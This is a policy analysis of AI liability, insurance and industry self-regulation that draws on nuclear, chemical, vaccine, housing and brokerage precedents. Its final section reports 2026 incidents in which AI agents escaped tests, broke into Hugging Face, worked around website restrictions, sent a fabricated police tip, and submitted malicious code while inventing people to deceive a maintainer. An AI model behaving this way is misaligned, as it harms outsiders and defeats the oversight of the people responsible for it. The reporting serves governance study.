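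Critics find the comparison with dynamite weak. Blasting had visibly injured people before judges made it a special case, and everyone agrees that it is dangerous. Experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and AI may bring large benefits to people other than its makers. The break-ins have weakened the first objection by showing that agents can do unintended damage, though the harm fell far short of 100 deaths. The point about benefits seems less persuasive, because blasting also makes tunnels possible, which benefit many people who never handle explosives.

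Some of these critics would rather define specific duties and reverse the burden of proof, so that a developer would have to show it met them. They point out that courts have decided negligence cases about complicated engineering and medicine, and can hear experts on AI too. They add that strict product liability often brings fault back in, because proving that a design is defective can amount to proving that somebody designed it badly. American courts have moved toward this, often judging a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which resembles a negligence inquiry.

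Specific duties work well when experts know which precautions are effective, such as testing a triage tool on women's symptoms. They work less well for new dangers, as Weil argues, because nobody can specify precautions that don't exist yet. They also do little for people with small claims. If a claim is worth £20,000 and a dispute between AI experts costs £200,000, a rule that requires proof of fault will usually mean that the company pays nothing.

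A third approach is to leave the division of risk to contract. Software companies have long sold their products "as is" and disclaimed liability in terms that customers can't negotiate. Dean Ball, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), credits this "liability wall" with helping American software flourish, and warns that tort claims could halt that dynamism. But he doubts that the wall can or should last for AI, and asks who would pay if an agent harmed an outsider in a way its user couldn't have foreseen. A contract between the company and the user doesn't resolve this well, because the outsider never agreed to it.

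### Why insurers are excluding AI

Strict liability spreads losses only if companies can insure against them. The newsletter article *The coverage gap* (April 2026) reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

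In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, published ready-made exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for both bodily injury and "advertising injury", such as defamation or copyright infringement in marketing. Another removes only the advertising cover. A medical software vendor whose renewed policy included the broader exclusion might be uninsured when a patient sued. If the vendor also couldn't afford to pay damages, the patient would recover very little, even if the vendor was strictly liable.

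Insurers can cope with large individual claims. A Minnesota solar company is seeking more than $110 million from Google over an AI search summary that described a nonexistent lawsuit against the company. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. He worries more about thousands of claims arriving at once because a widely used model has failed.

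To see the worry, suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance per year of a £1 million claim. It expects to pay £10 million a year. If the claims are independent, an insurer with £22 million available would run short less than once in a thousand years.

Now suppose that every hospital uses the same model, which has a 1% chance per year of failing everywhere. The expected cost is still £10 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and owe £1 billion in a year when the model failed. Its £22 million would cover about 2% of those claims. If the hospitals were spread evenly over ten independent models, at least one model would fail in roughly one year in ten, producing £100 million of claims, more than four times the insurer's £22 million. Real failures are rarely so complete, but hospitals, banks and shops increasingly depend on the same few developers,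 so an insurer that covers different industries could still face many claims at once.

Insurers also lack a long record of AI losses from which to estimate that 1%. They would charge for this uncertainty, and a small vendor may not be able to afford the price even if its product is good.

Some insurers now sell cover for AI risks. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, began selling AI liability cover to small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. It includes bodily injury from physical systems that AI controls and damage that follows from AI-written instructions. QBE offers cover for fines under the EU's AI Act, but only to customers that can show they comply with the Act's governance rules. A condition like that gives a company a reason to do safety work before anything goes wrong. Without conditions, or premiums that rise with risk, insurance can make a company less careful because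 the insurer pays for its mistakes.

Neither product would cover a catastrophe caused by one of the leading models. A proposal published by Lawfare would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that exceed what the responsible company can pay. It is modeled on US state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the policies of a competitor that fails. If a company caused $50 billion of harm and could pay only $20 billion, its rivals would owe the other $30 billion. This would give the companies a strong reason to monitor one another's safety work, but making a careful company pay for its rivals would be fair only if it had some power to inspect them.

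## How other hazardous industries shared safety costs

American nuclear operators already work under a version of an arrangement proposed for AI in Lawfare, in which careful companies help pay for another company's disaster. Chemical makers, vaccine makers, housebuilders and stockbrokers have shared safety work or its costs in other ways, usually after an accident or a scandal.

### A bill for someone else's accident

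When nuclear power was new, Congress generally believed that nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit on liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set a limit and ensured that money up to that amount would be available to victims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners must assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public. After a severe release, they must also waive most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

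The money comes in layers:

1. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the average premium for a site with one reactor as about $1.1 million in 2025.
2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 covered reactors split the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor, no matter whose plant failed.
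3. A 5% surcharge can raise that to $165.9 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond that.

Suppose an accident causes $2.4 billion of damage. The site's insurance pays $500 million, and the remaining $1.9 billion comes to $20 million per reactor. A company that owns ten reactors in other states, all with perfect records, owes $200 million.

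Reactor operators pay roughly in proportion to the risk they contribute, measured by their number of reactors. The only allowance for ability to pay is an annual limit of $24.7 million per reactor. A full $158 million bill would therefore take more than six years to pay, so some victims might have to wait for their money.

The first layer has worked. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million, roughly half of the private cover then available. They began paying evacuated families' living expenses almost immediately, although the last lawsuit ended only in 2003. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how willingly blameless operators would pay for a rival's accident.

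Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because the industry doesn't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims get money faster and more reliably than they would by suing a bankrupt utility. That is probably true of a $10 billion accident, but the victims of a $90 billion one would depend on Congress for about half of their compensation.

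The fund also shrinks when reactors close. The U.S. *Senate Report 109-99* counted 103 reactors in the mid-2000s, with owners owing up to $95.8 million for each. Congress has since raised the charge with inflation, so the total has kept growing even though fewer owners share it.

Reactors under 100 megawatts don't contribute to the second layer. The company NuScale designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. The plant could produce 462 megawatts and its owner would owe nothing for accidents elsewhere, while the owner of a single 100-megawatt reactor could owe $165.9 million. AI laws with computing thresholds have the same weakness, since a company can build several models just below the threshold.

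### Peer review after Three Mile Island

Nuclear plant operators share safety work as well as compensation. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains that the Three Mile Island accident convinced them that one company's bad performance could destroy public confidence in all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from one company to inspect another's plants. The article, written by a member of the Institute's advisory board, credits it with making plants safer and more profitable.

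The Institute is a private body and can't fine anyone or close a plant, but a utility can't easily leave it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at every site, and the only insurer that sells it is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) notes that this insurer requires its members to join the Institute. A utility that quit the Institute's peer review would therefore lose the insurance it needs to operate.

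The Institute normally keeps its findings confidential, which helps plant staff speak frankly. Trout describes an exception in which managers ignored the Institute's warnings. The Institute sent the warnings to the utility's board and to the Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The Institute is a private inspector, and its warnings had this effect because the Commission, a public regulator, also received them.

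Nuclear operators also pay for their regulator. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), fees from applicants and licensees must cover about 100% of the commission's budget, excluding some items.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, while each plant produces more energy.

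### Chemical companies without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the main American chemical trade association started Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes for its members. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes it as a response to the industry's bad public image. Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes across industries, observes that they have emerged where people think an industry is unsafe or can't be trusted.

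The programme had no formula for dividing costs among members. Each member paid for its own improvements, and companies outside the association paid nothing but still benefited if the industry's reputation recovered. In its first decade, the programme had no independent certification and no penalties for members that did not meet its requirements.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked by comparing members' toxic emissions with those of non-members. Their sample covered about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and they allowed for the size of each plant and what it made. Members tended to be dirtier to begin with, and after the programme started they improved more slowly than non-members.

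King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. A company with a terrible record has the most to gain from a respectable logo, and if nobody checks, it can use the logo without improving. In 2002 Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that membership in the programme involved few costs and no enforcement. Georgia-Pacific, a member, still considered the programme effective.

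One weakness of this comparison is that companies chose whether to join Responsible Care. Those that joined may have had older plants that were harder to clean up, in which case they would have improved slowly anyway. We can't conclude that the program made its members worse, but these results make it hard to believe that it made them much better.

The association later made audits compulsory. In the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, Basta called this evolution "remarkable" and thought the chemical industry was by then ahead of other manufacturers.

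### A charge on every vaccine dose

In the early 1980s, American parents sued vaccine makers over injuries they blamed on the whooping cough vaccine. Prices rose and several companies stopped making vaccines, which worried health officials more than the injuries did. Congress created a no-fault compensation fund in 1986.

Vaccine manufacturers pay 75 cents into the fund for each disease that a dose protects against, so a flu shot carries a charge of $0.75 and a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot carries $2.25. An injured person can claim from the fund. An official table lists injuries and the period in which each usually appears. If the claimant's injury matches the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the claimant must prove the link, which can take years.

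The vaccine injury fund had paid more than $5 billion to more than 11,000 claimants by 2025. Companies kept making vaccines, partly because the law that created the fund also gave them strong protection against lawsuits. The law was less generous to injured people, because Congress capped payments for pain and suffering at $250,000 and didn't adjust the cap for inflation.

The charge doesn't depend on how often a particular vaccine hurts people, so it gives a manufacturer no reason to make a safer one. Pressure to do so comes from the officials who license vaccines. The fund also pays for some mistakes that aren't the manufacturer's. Since 2017 the table has included shoulder injuries, which typically happen when someone inserts the needle too high, and these soon made up about half of new claims.

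That last feature would be useful for AI. In the triage case, a similar fund could pay the patient without anyone first having to decide whether the model, the vendor's form or the nurse caused the harm. If vendors paid 5p for each patient assessed, a million assessments would raise £50,000. But a careless vendor would pay the same 5p as a careful one, so vendors would also need to meet a minimum safety standard.

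### Housebuilders and unsafe towers

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, after flames spread up its combustible cladding. Thousands of other buildings in England turned out to have dangerous walls. Many flat owners living in them faced huge repair bills for defects they had not known about.

The government charged the building industry in two steps. First it asked large housebuilders to sign a contract to repair tall and medium-rise buildings they had worked on in the previous 30 years. More than 50 signed. An eligible company that refuses to join the scheme can be barred from starting new developments. This is a far more effective way to deal with companies that won't pay than expelling them from a club.

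The second step is the Building Safety Levy, which is meant to raise about £3.4 billion over ten years. Regulations made in 2025 set it to start on 1 October 2026. It applies to most new housing projects of ten homes or more, whether or not the builder has put up an unsafe tower. The rate depends on local house prices and ranges from £12.70 per square metre in County Durham to £100.35 in Kensington and Chelsea. It is halved on land that has been built on before. On new land, the levy for a 70-square-metre flat would be about £890 in County Durham and £7,020 in Kensington and Chelsea, excluding the charge for any shared corridors.

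Together, the two steps resemble Caney's hybrid account. Companies repair the defective buildings they can be linked to, and the rest of the industry helps pay to repair those whose builders have gone bankrupt or can't be traced. Charging more where homes are expensive also takes ability to pay into account, though only a little.

The levy is small compared with the total repair bill, which the government estimated in 2024 at between £12.6 billion and £22.4 billion. Work had not yet begun on about half of the buildings it had identified. Because the levy is a tax on new homes, it also charges nothing to the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation, among which the public inquiry found "systematic dishonesty". The government could more easily make housebuilders pay because they need official permission for their next project.

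### Brokers who pay their own supervisor

American stockbrokers pay for a private organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to supervise them. Congress first authorised this kind of body in 1938, after the crash of 1929 and the frauds it exposed. FINRA now oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 people. Member firms pay fees based partly on their revenue and number of staff, so a large firm pays more than a small one even when only the small one is dishonest.

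FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and fines or bans those that break the rules. Firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it. It works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Smith (2026), who runs FINRA's complex investigations, described its role to Congress as supporting the SEC.

FINRA has the compulsory membership and real penalties that Responsible Care lacked, but these haven't made it a reliable watchdog. Its own 2009 review found that its examiners had missed several chances to uncover a $7 billion fraud by the financier Allen Stanford. In 2026 it moved certain firms from a four-year inspection cycle to a six-year one, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*. It also chose two people with industry ties to review its enforcement work. Inspecting low-risk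 firms less often may be a sensible use of staff, but it's hard to be confident of that when the firms being inspected fund FINRA.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, a Roosevelt Institute piece, Steele (2026) argues that such bodies can be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Steele worries about a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The 2008 crisis supports the first point. FINRA supervised brokers, but much of the danger had built up in mortgage lenders, banks and an insurance company, over which it had no authority. An AI body that supervised only the leading developers could miss the vendor in the hospital case in the same way.

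Other critics think FINRA has too much power. The Cato Institute points out that FINRA's decisions can effectively put a firm out of business, and that courts are already hearing objections to private bodies that make and enforce public rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has a chance to review the decision. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an AI standards body modeled on FINRA. The ruling affects supporters of that proposal and anyone else who wants to copy FINRA. If the private body needs a government agency to confirm its toughest penalties, an agency will have to be given the authority and staff to do so.

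### Why it is hard to isolate the cause

These histories do not prove that insurance, peer review or penalties improved safety, because too much else changed at the same time. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules, utilities retrained their operators, and some of the weaker plants closed. Every American operator joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so there are no similar plants without peer review to compare.

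A long period without a rare disaster may also be luck. If a major accident happens on average once in 40 years, there is a 47% chance of none in the next 30 years even if nobody changes anything. Counts of smaller incidents are better evidence because there are more of them. A tenfold fall in those counts is too large to be luck, but it doesn't show how much was due to the Institute's work and how much to the Commission's.

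The same caution applies to Trout's example of workplace injuries. American states made employers liable for these injuries regardless of fault in the 1910s, and insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. This is a plausible success for strict liability, but the period he cites starts a decade or so after the laws and includes a depression, a world war and two decades of improvements in machinery.

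Comparing industries can suggest which features to try but can't measure what each one contributes, because there are only five industries and at least that many differences among them. Nuclear power and chemicals both had a disaster and a frightened public, but only nuclear power got a strict private inspector. Insurance might explain the difference, or it might be that American utilities mostly didn't compete for the same customers, or that a reactor is easier to inspect than a thousand different chemical processes.

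### Trout's plan for AI developers

In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes applying a version of the nuclear regime to developers of the most advanced AI. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A law might define these by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as biological weapons) or what was affected (such as a power grid).

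For these events, the developer's liability would be strict, capped and exclusive, meaning that nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. Trout argues that because a company can't lose more than it has, a cap set well above its assets, with compulsory insurance up to that cap, makes more money available than unlimited liability without insurance. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful, and expects it would mainly make them do less.

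Shavell's work on companies that can't pay for the harm they cause explains part of the case for the plan's insurance. Trout adds a "winner's curse," in which the company that races ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. A premium turns an uncertain future cost, which an optimist can ignore, into a definite cost this year.

Setting that premium requires an estimate of how often accidents will happen. According to Trout's 2026 article, nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year), which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The insurers had a reason to be accurate because they would have to pay for the losses. A government report of the time estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years. For a loss of $500 million, the insurers' estimate implies an expected cost of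 $1.25 million per reactor each year, and the government's implies $25,000.

AI insurers have even less history to work with. But Trout thinks they have an advantage because they can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, whereas nobody can test a reactor by causing a meltdown. Even crude premiums based on a company's size and how widely people use its models would make rapid growth more expensive.

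Sceptics, including the scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, doubt that liability insurers will price AI risk in a way that encourages safety. Insured companies may become less careful, and insurers may save more by spending on lawyers than on safety. Trout concedes that after some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. He thinks disclosure laws and no-fault liability would make this less tempting, since there would be less to gain from hiding fault.

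By 2026 Trout preferred a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the AI companies would own together. Each company would pay according to its risk and level of activity, and none would control the board on its own. If the companies wouldn't form a mutual, the government could make insurance compulsory and more or less force insurers to provide it through a shared pool. Trout now works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, though he finished the research before joining it.

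A mutual would probably do more for safety than ordinary insurance policies, especially since some insurers are already excluding AI claims. But it would have far fewer members than the nuclear pool. Price-Anderson spreads $16.3 billion over 95 reactors, so no owner pays more than $165.9 million per reactor. Five AI developers sharing the same amount equally would owe more than $3 billion each, or $40 billion each if the total were Trout's $200 billion. Equal shares would also be harder to justify, because one developer might have a hundred times as many users as another, and AI has no unit of risk as convenient as a reactor.

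Trout's plan also departs from the nuclear precedent in whom it holds liable. Price-Anderson puts liability on the utility that runs the reactor and protects the company that designed it, which is closer to making an AI deployer liable and protecting the developer. Trout does the opposite because he expects developers to be the cheapest cost avoiders, increasingly so as models become more autonomous and deployers understand less about them. This is reasonable when a model on the developer's own servers causes a catastrophe, because the developer is then also the operator. It is less obviously reasonable if a customer has removed the model's safeguards or connected it to dangerous equipment.

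### Where AI differs

| | US nuclear power | US stockbroking | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in the scheme | Owners of 95 large reactors | More than 3,200 firms | Potentially a few leading developers, many smaller ones and far more deployers |
| Detecting failures | Instruments record most of them | Losses appear eventually, though fraud can stay hidden for years | Many errors leave no record |
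| Public regulator behind the industry's own body | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | SEC | EU's AI Office; no general US equivalent |
| Can outsiders copy the hazard? | No | No | Yes, if the developer publishes the weights |

AI looks most like nuclear power at the top of the industry, where a handful of companies build similar models and a disaster at one would hurt them all. But these companies compete far more fiercely than utilities do. According to the Los Angeles Times article, few of them would lend their best engineers to an inspection team or risk exposing trade secrets, so it suggests hiring independent engineers instead. *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies competition law as the main legal limit on industry self-regulation, because companies that agree on rules and share information may also be agreeing not to compete. Rivals can probably exchange reports of dangerous failures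 without much trouble, but they would need much more careful legal advice before agreeing to delay a release.

Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear energy the closest parallel to advanced AI in its potential for catastrophe, but recognise that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear. That uncertainty makes it harder to design a scheme that pays out after an "accident". When a reactor releases radiation, everyone can agree that it happened and roughly where the radiation went. Tran places nuclear accidents among the less complex risks, while AI risks can range from one false statement about a politician to a financial crash or slow damage to a culture. A fund could hardly cover all of these with one definition of an accident or one formula for sharing the cost.

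The most important difference between these industry bodies may be whether a public regulator backs them. The nuclear institute's warnings had force because the Commission could act on them, and brokers obey FINRA because they can't trade without it. The Los Angeles Times article expresses doubt that any American government can now make a credible threat to intervene in AI. If so, an American AI standards body could resemble Responsible Care more than the nuclear institute, at least until Congress passes a law. A similar body might do better in the EU, where developers and deployers face a regulator with real powers. Checking compliance would be difficult anywhere, though. Koonin (2026) argues that the problem of verifying how companies develop AI makes enforcement fundamentally different from enforcement for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses.

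These industries offer little guidance on open-weight models. Each scheme depends on officials being able to identify whom to charge, through a reactor licence, a dose leaving the factory or an application to build flats. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives officials that opportunity only once, on the day of release. Officials could require insurance or a payment then, but they would have to set the amount before anyone had used the model. If the developer later lost its insurance, it couldn't recall the copies, whereas a utility that loses its licence has to shut down its reactor.

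## The 2026 incidents and the industry's shared commitments

American utilities set up their peer-review institute after Three Mile Island. The AI industry had a series of accidents in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of tests and into other people's computer systems. The damage was small compared with that of a reactor accident. But the agents belonged to the companies with the most money and expertise, and by the end of September six companies had signed a joint commitment to improve.

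Case reports can show who held which controls when something went wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens because they cover only what someone noticed and chose to publish. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. The few incidents that became public may not be typical.

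### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models, including an unreleased internal research model, on a set of hacking exercises. Agents running mainly on the unreleased model got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reconstructs the case from both companies' reports and an outside investigation. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages over five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack without any person telling them to. Some agents refused to take part.

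OpenAI controlled the model and the test, and ran the test without the safeguards and monitoring it uses for its products. Hugging Face controlled the target, and its security software detected signs of the break-in but failed to raise an urgent alarm. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

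OpenAI could have prevented the break-in most easily. One of its teams had noticed worrying behaviour in late May, about six weeks earlier, and the company's response was inadequate. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach, but such estimates tend to be optimistic because the company now knows what to look for. Its finding that the behaviour became about a hundred times rarer in the set-up it uses for products is stronger evidence, because OpenAI already had that precaution and hadn't applied it to its own tests.

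Outside services besides Hugging Face were also involved that summer. According to Fladgate, Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal in June. OpenAI then disclosed further incidents involving US federal agencies.

### A British test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking evaluation 122 times between 25 and 28 July. It deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI hadn't authorised. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35. In the most serious case, Claude submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and invented people to persuade the project's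 maintainer to accept it.

Here, different parties held the controls. Anthropic built the model, AISI designed the test and ran the model, and the maintainer looked after the target. The maintainer helped prevent harm by refusing the code, as did a member of the public who had isolated it from other systems. Neither had agreed to be part of a test.

The easiest way for AISI to prevent the incident would have been to keep the test off the real internet. Clearer instructions to the model might not have been enough. AISI later replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attack. Part of the duty therefore returns to Anthropic, because only the developer can retrain the model. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment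 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to know how much better they would behave outside a test.

AISI's report is unusual because it gives the number of runs as well as the number of failures. Ten failures in 122 runs can't be taken as a product's failure rate, though, since AISI says the conditions didn't reflect how companies make these models available to the public. Asianet Newsable's *Jamie Dimon Reportedly Wants Banks, Tech Giants, Utilities, And Other Sectors* quotes the institute's view that harm can come from capable agents in research settings as well as from people who misuse public models.

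### Anthropic's October disclosures

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case from July, described in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

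Anthropic could have prevented these cases most easily because it controlled the model and the setting, while the website owners controlled only the targets. A police tip line, for example, has to accept messages from strangers, so it can't do much to protect itself without losing its purpose. Anthropic's response is good evidence that it was better placed to act, since it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations even though it called the impact minimal. The drawback is that a model that behaves well offline may behave differently on the real internet, and somebody has to test for that before customers use the model.

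| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI's test | Anthropic's October disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI | Built by Anthropic, run by AISI | Anthropic |
| Test setting | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
| Target | Hugging Face | The open-source maintainer | Website owners, including public agencies |
| Who detected it | Hugging Face found the break-in, OpenAI traced the source | The maintainer objected, AISI documented it | Anthropic, about two months late in the police case |
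| Easiest prevention | OpenAI | AISI, with Anthropic's help | Anthropic |

### Duties by position

Lemieux and Abouzeid, researchers at Georgetown University, propose a general way to assign the duty to prevent such incidents. In a table based on 18 incidents, they allocate it according to what each party controls and could foresee, its resources and its institutional role. They say explicitly that this allocation doesn't settle blame or legal liability, so the table is a list of forward-looking duties.

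- The developer controls training, monitoring and the rules for stopping a model. It has the main duty in most kinds of incident, including break-ins by one agent or by many.
- The evaluation partner or deployer controls the environment, including how well it is isolated and what the agent may touch. It shares the main duty when a single agent oversteps its limits.
- The operator gives a deployed agent its instructions and permissions. It has the main duty when an agent deceives or pressures outsiders.
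- Platforms and victims control their own accounts and servers, and share the duty for several kinds of incident.

The AI system itself gets no duty, since it controls none of these conditions. Porter and colleagues took the same view.

The table fits the Hugging Face case well. OpenAI has the main duty and Hugging Face a smaller one. Lemieux and Abouzeid add that being able to stop an attack doesn't by itself oblige a victim to do so, which seems right for a company that had never heard of the test. The table fits the AISI case less well. The invented identities count as deceiving outsiders, for which the operator has the main duty. The table lists AISI as an evaluation partner, but AISI also gave the agents their instructions.

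Putting evaluation partners and deployers in one row is also crude, because an evaluator chooses the environment and may switch off the safeguards, while a hospital that subscribes to a triage assistant does neither. In all three incidents the trouble started during testing or inside the company that built the model, so no hospital, bank or airline could have prevented it. Much of what the industry later promised concerns this early stage, which deployers don't see.

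### A club with a small fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, three years before these incidents, to support safety research and agree on good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. TechCentral noted in July 2026 that Elon Musk's xAI was the only major developer of frontier models (the most advanced AI models) that was not a member.

In October 2023 the Forum announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, with money from its four founders and several philanthropists. The fund pays independent researchers to study and test advanced models. In 2025 the members also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

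The fund comes close to a shared duty, since the companies pool money for work that could benefit all of them. But it is tiny, at ten million dollars, which is roughly what nine single-reactor nuclear sites together pay for liability insurance in a year. The Forum is a voluntary association, so its weakness resembles that of Responsible Care in its first decade. By the end of September 2026, Forum members Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that models had escaped from their test environments, according to Fladgate.

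### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a stronger proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which calls for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because testing on this scale needs expensive staff and a great deal of computing power.

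At first, developers would volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Developers would also work with the body to fix serious weaknesses found after release. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

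Models below the frontier would be exempt, which Hassabis says would be likely to benefit start-ups and universities. The exemption depends on the model rather than the company, so a start-up that built a frontier model would be covered. Hassabis would define the frontier by results on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Laws based on computing power can miss a small model with a dangerous speciality, and benchmarks avoid that problem if they cover the speciality. The triage vendor and the hospital would have no duties under the scheme.

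A review tied to release would have come too late for Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't released the research model behind the attack. It might have helped more in the AISI case, because Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 weeks before the British test, and a reviewer running the same test could have seen the same behaviour earlier.

Hassabis's rivals mostly liked the plan. TechCentral reports support from the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI, and Musk called it a good starting point. Predictability was part of the appeal, because in June the US government had put export controls on two new Anthropic models days after launch, and Anthropic had to disable both worldwide overnight. Dario Amodei agreed with the direction but wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, as he later explained in his outline for legislation.

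### From a federal regulator to a private one

The Trump administration was working on a similar idea. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story from July, describes a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. An independent regulator would vet models and report to the SEC, as FINRA does. The people who described the plan couldn't say what tests it would require, who would pay for them or what exactly the SEC would do.

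Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of reporting by the technology news site The Information. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved.

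The three companies took up the suggestion. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that they were planning a standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would have four main jobs:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
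- writing rules for how developers report safety incidents
- working out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors.

Much about the Authority was still undecided in late September. 李 reports disagreement over whether it should test models itself, since a centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of this work but may lack the resources for all of it. The membership rules were also undecided. The planners didn't expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many open-source developers, though a model that reached the Authority's threshold could come under its standards later. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers. The planners had discussed well-known candidates for the top jobs but had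 not yet approached some of them.

The Authority is private, like the body Hassabis had described, but it has no public regulator supervising it. FINRA has missed large frauds even with the SEC supervising it, so a similar body without a supervisor is at a disadvantage.

### The White House accord

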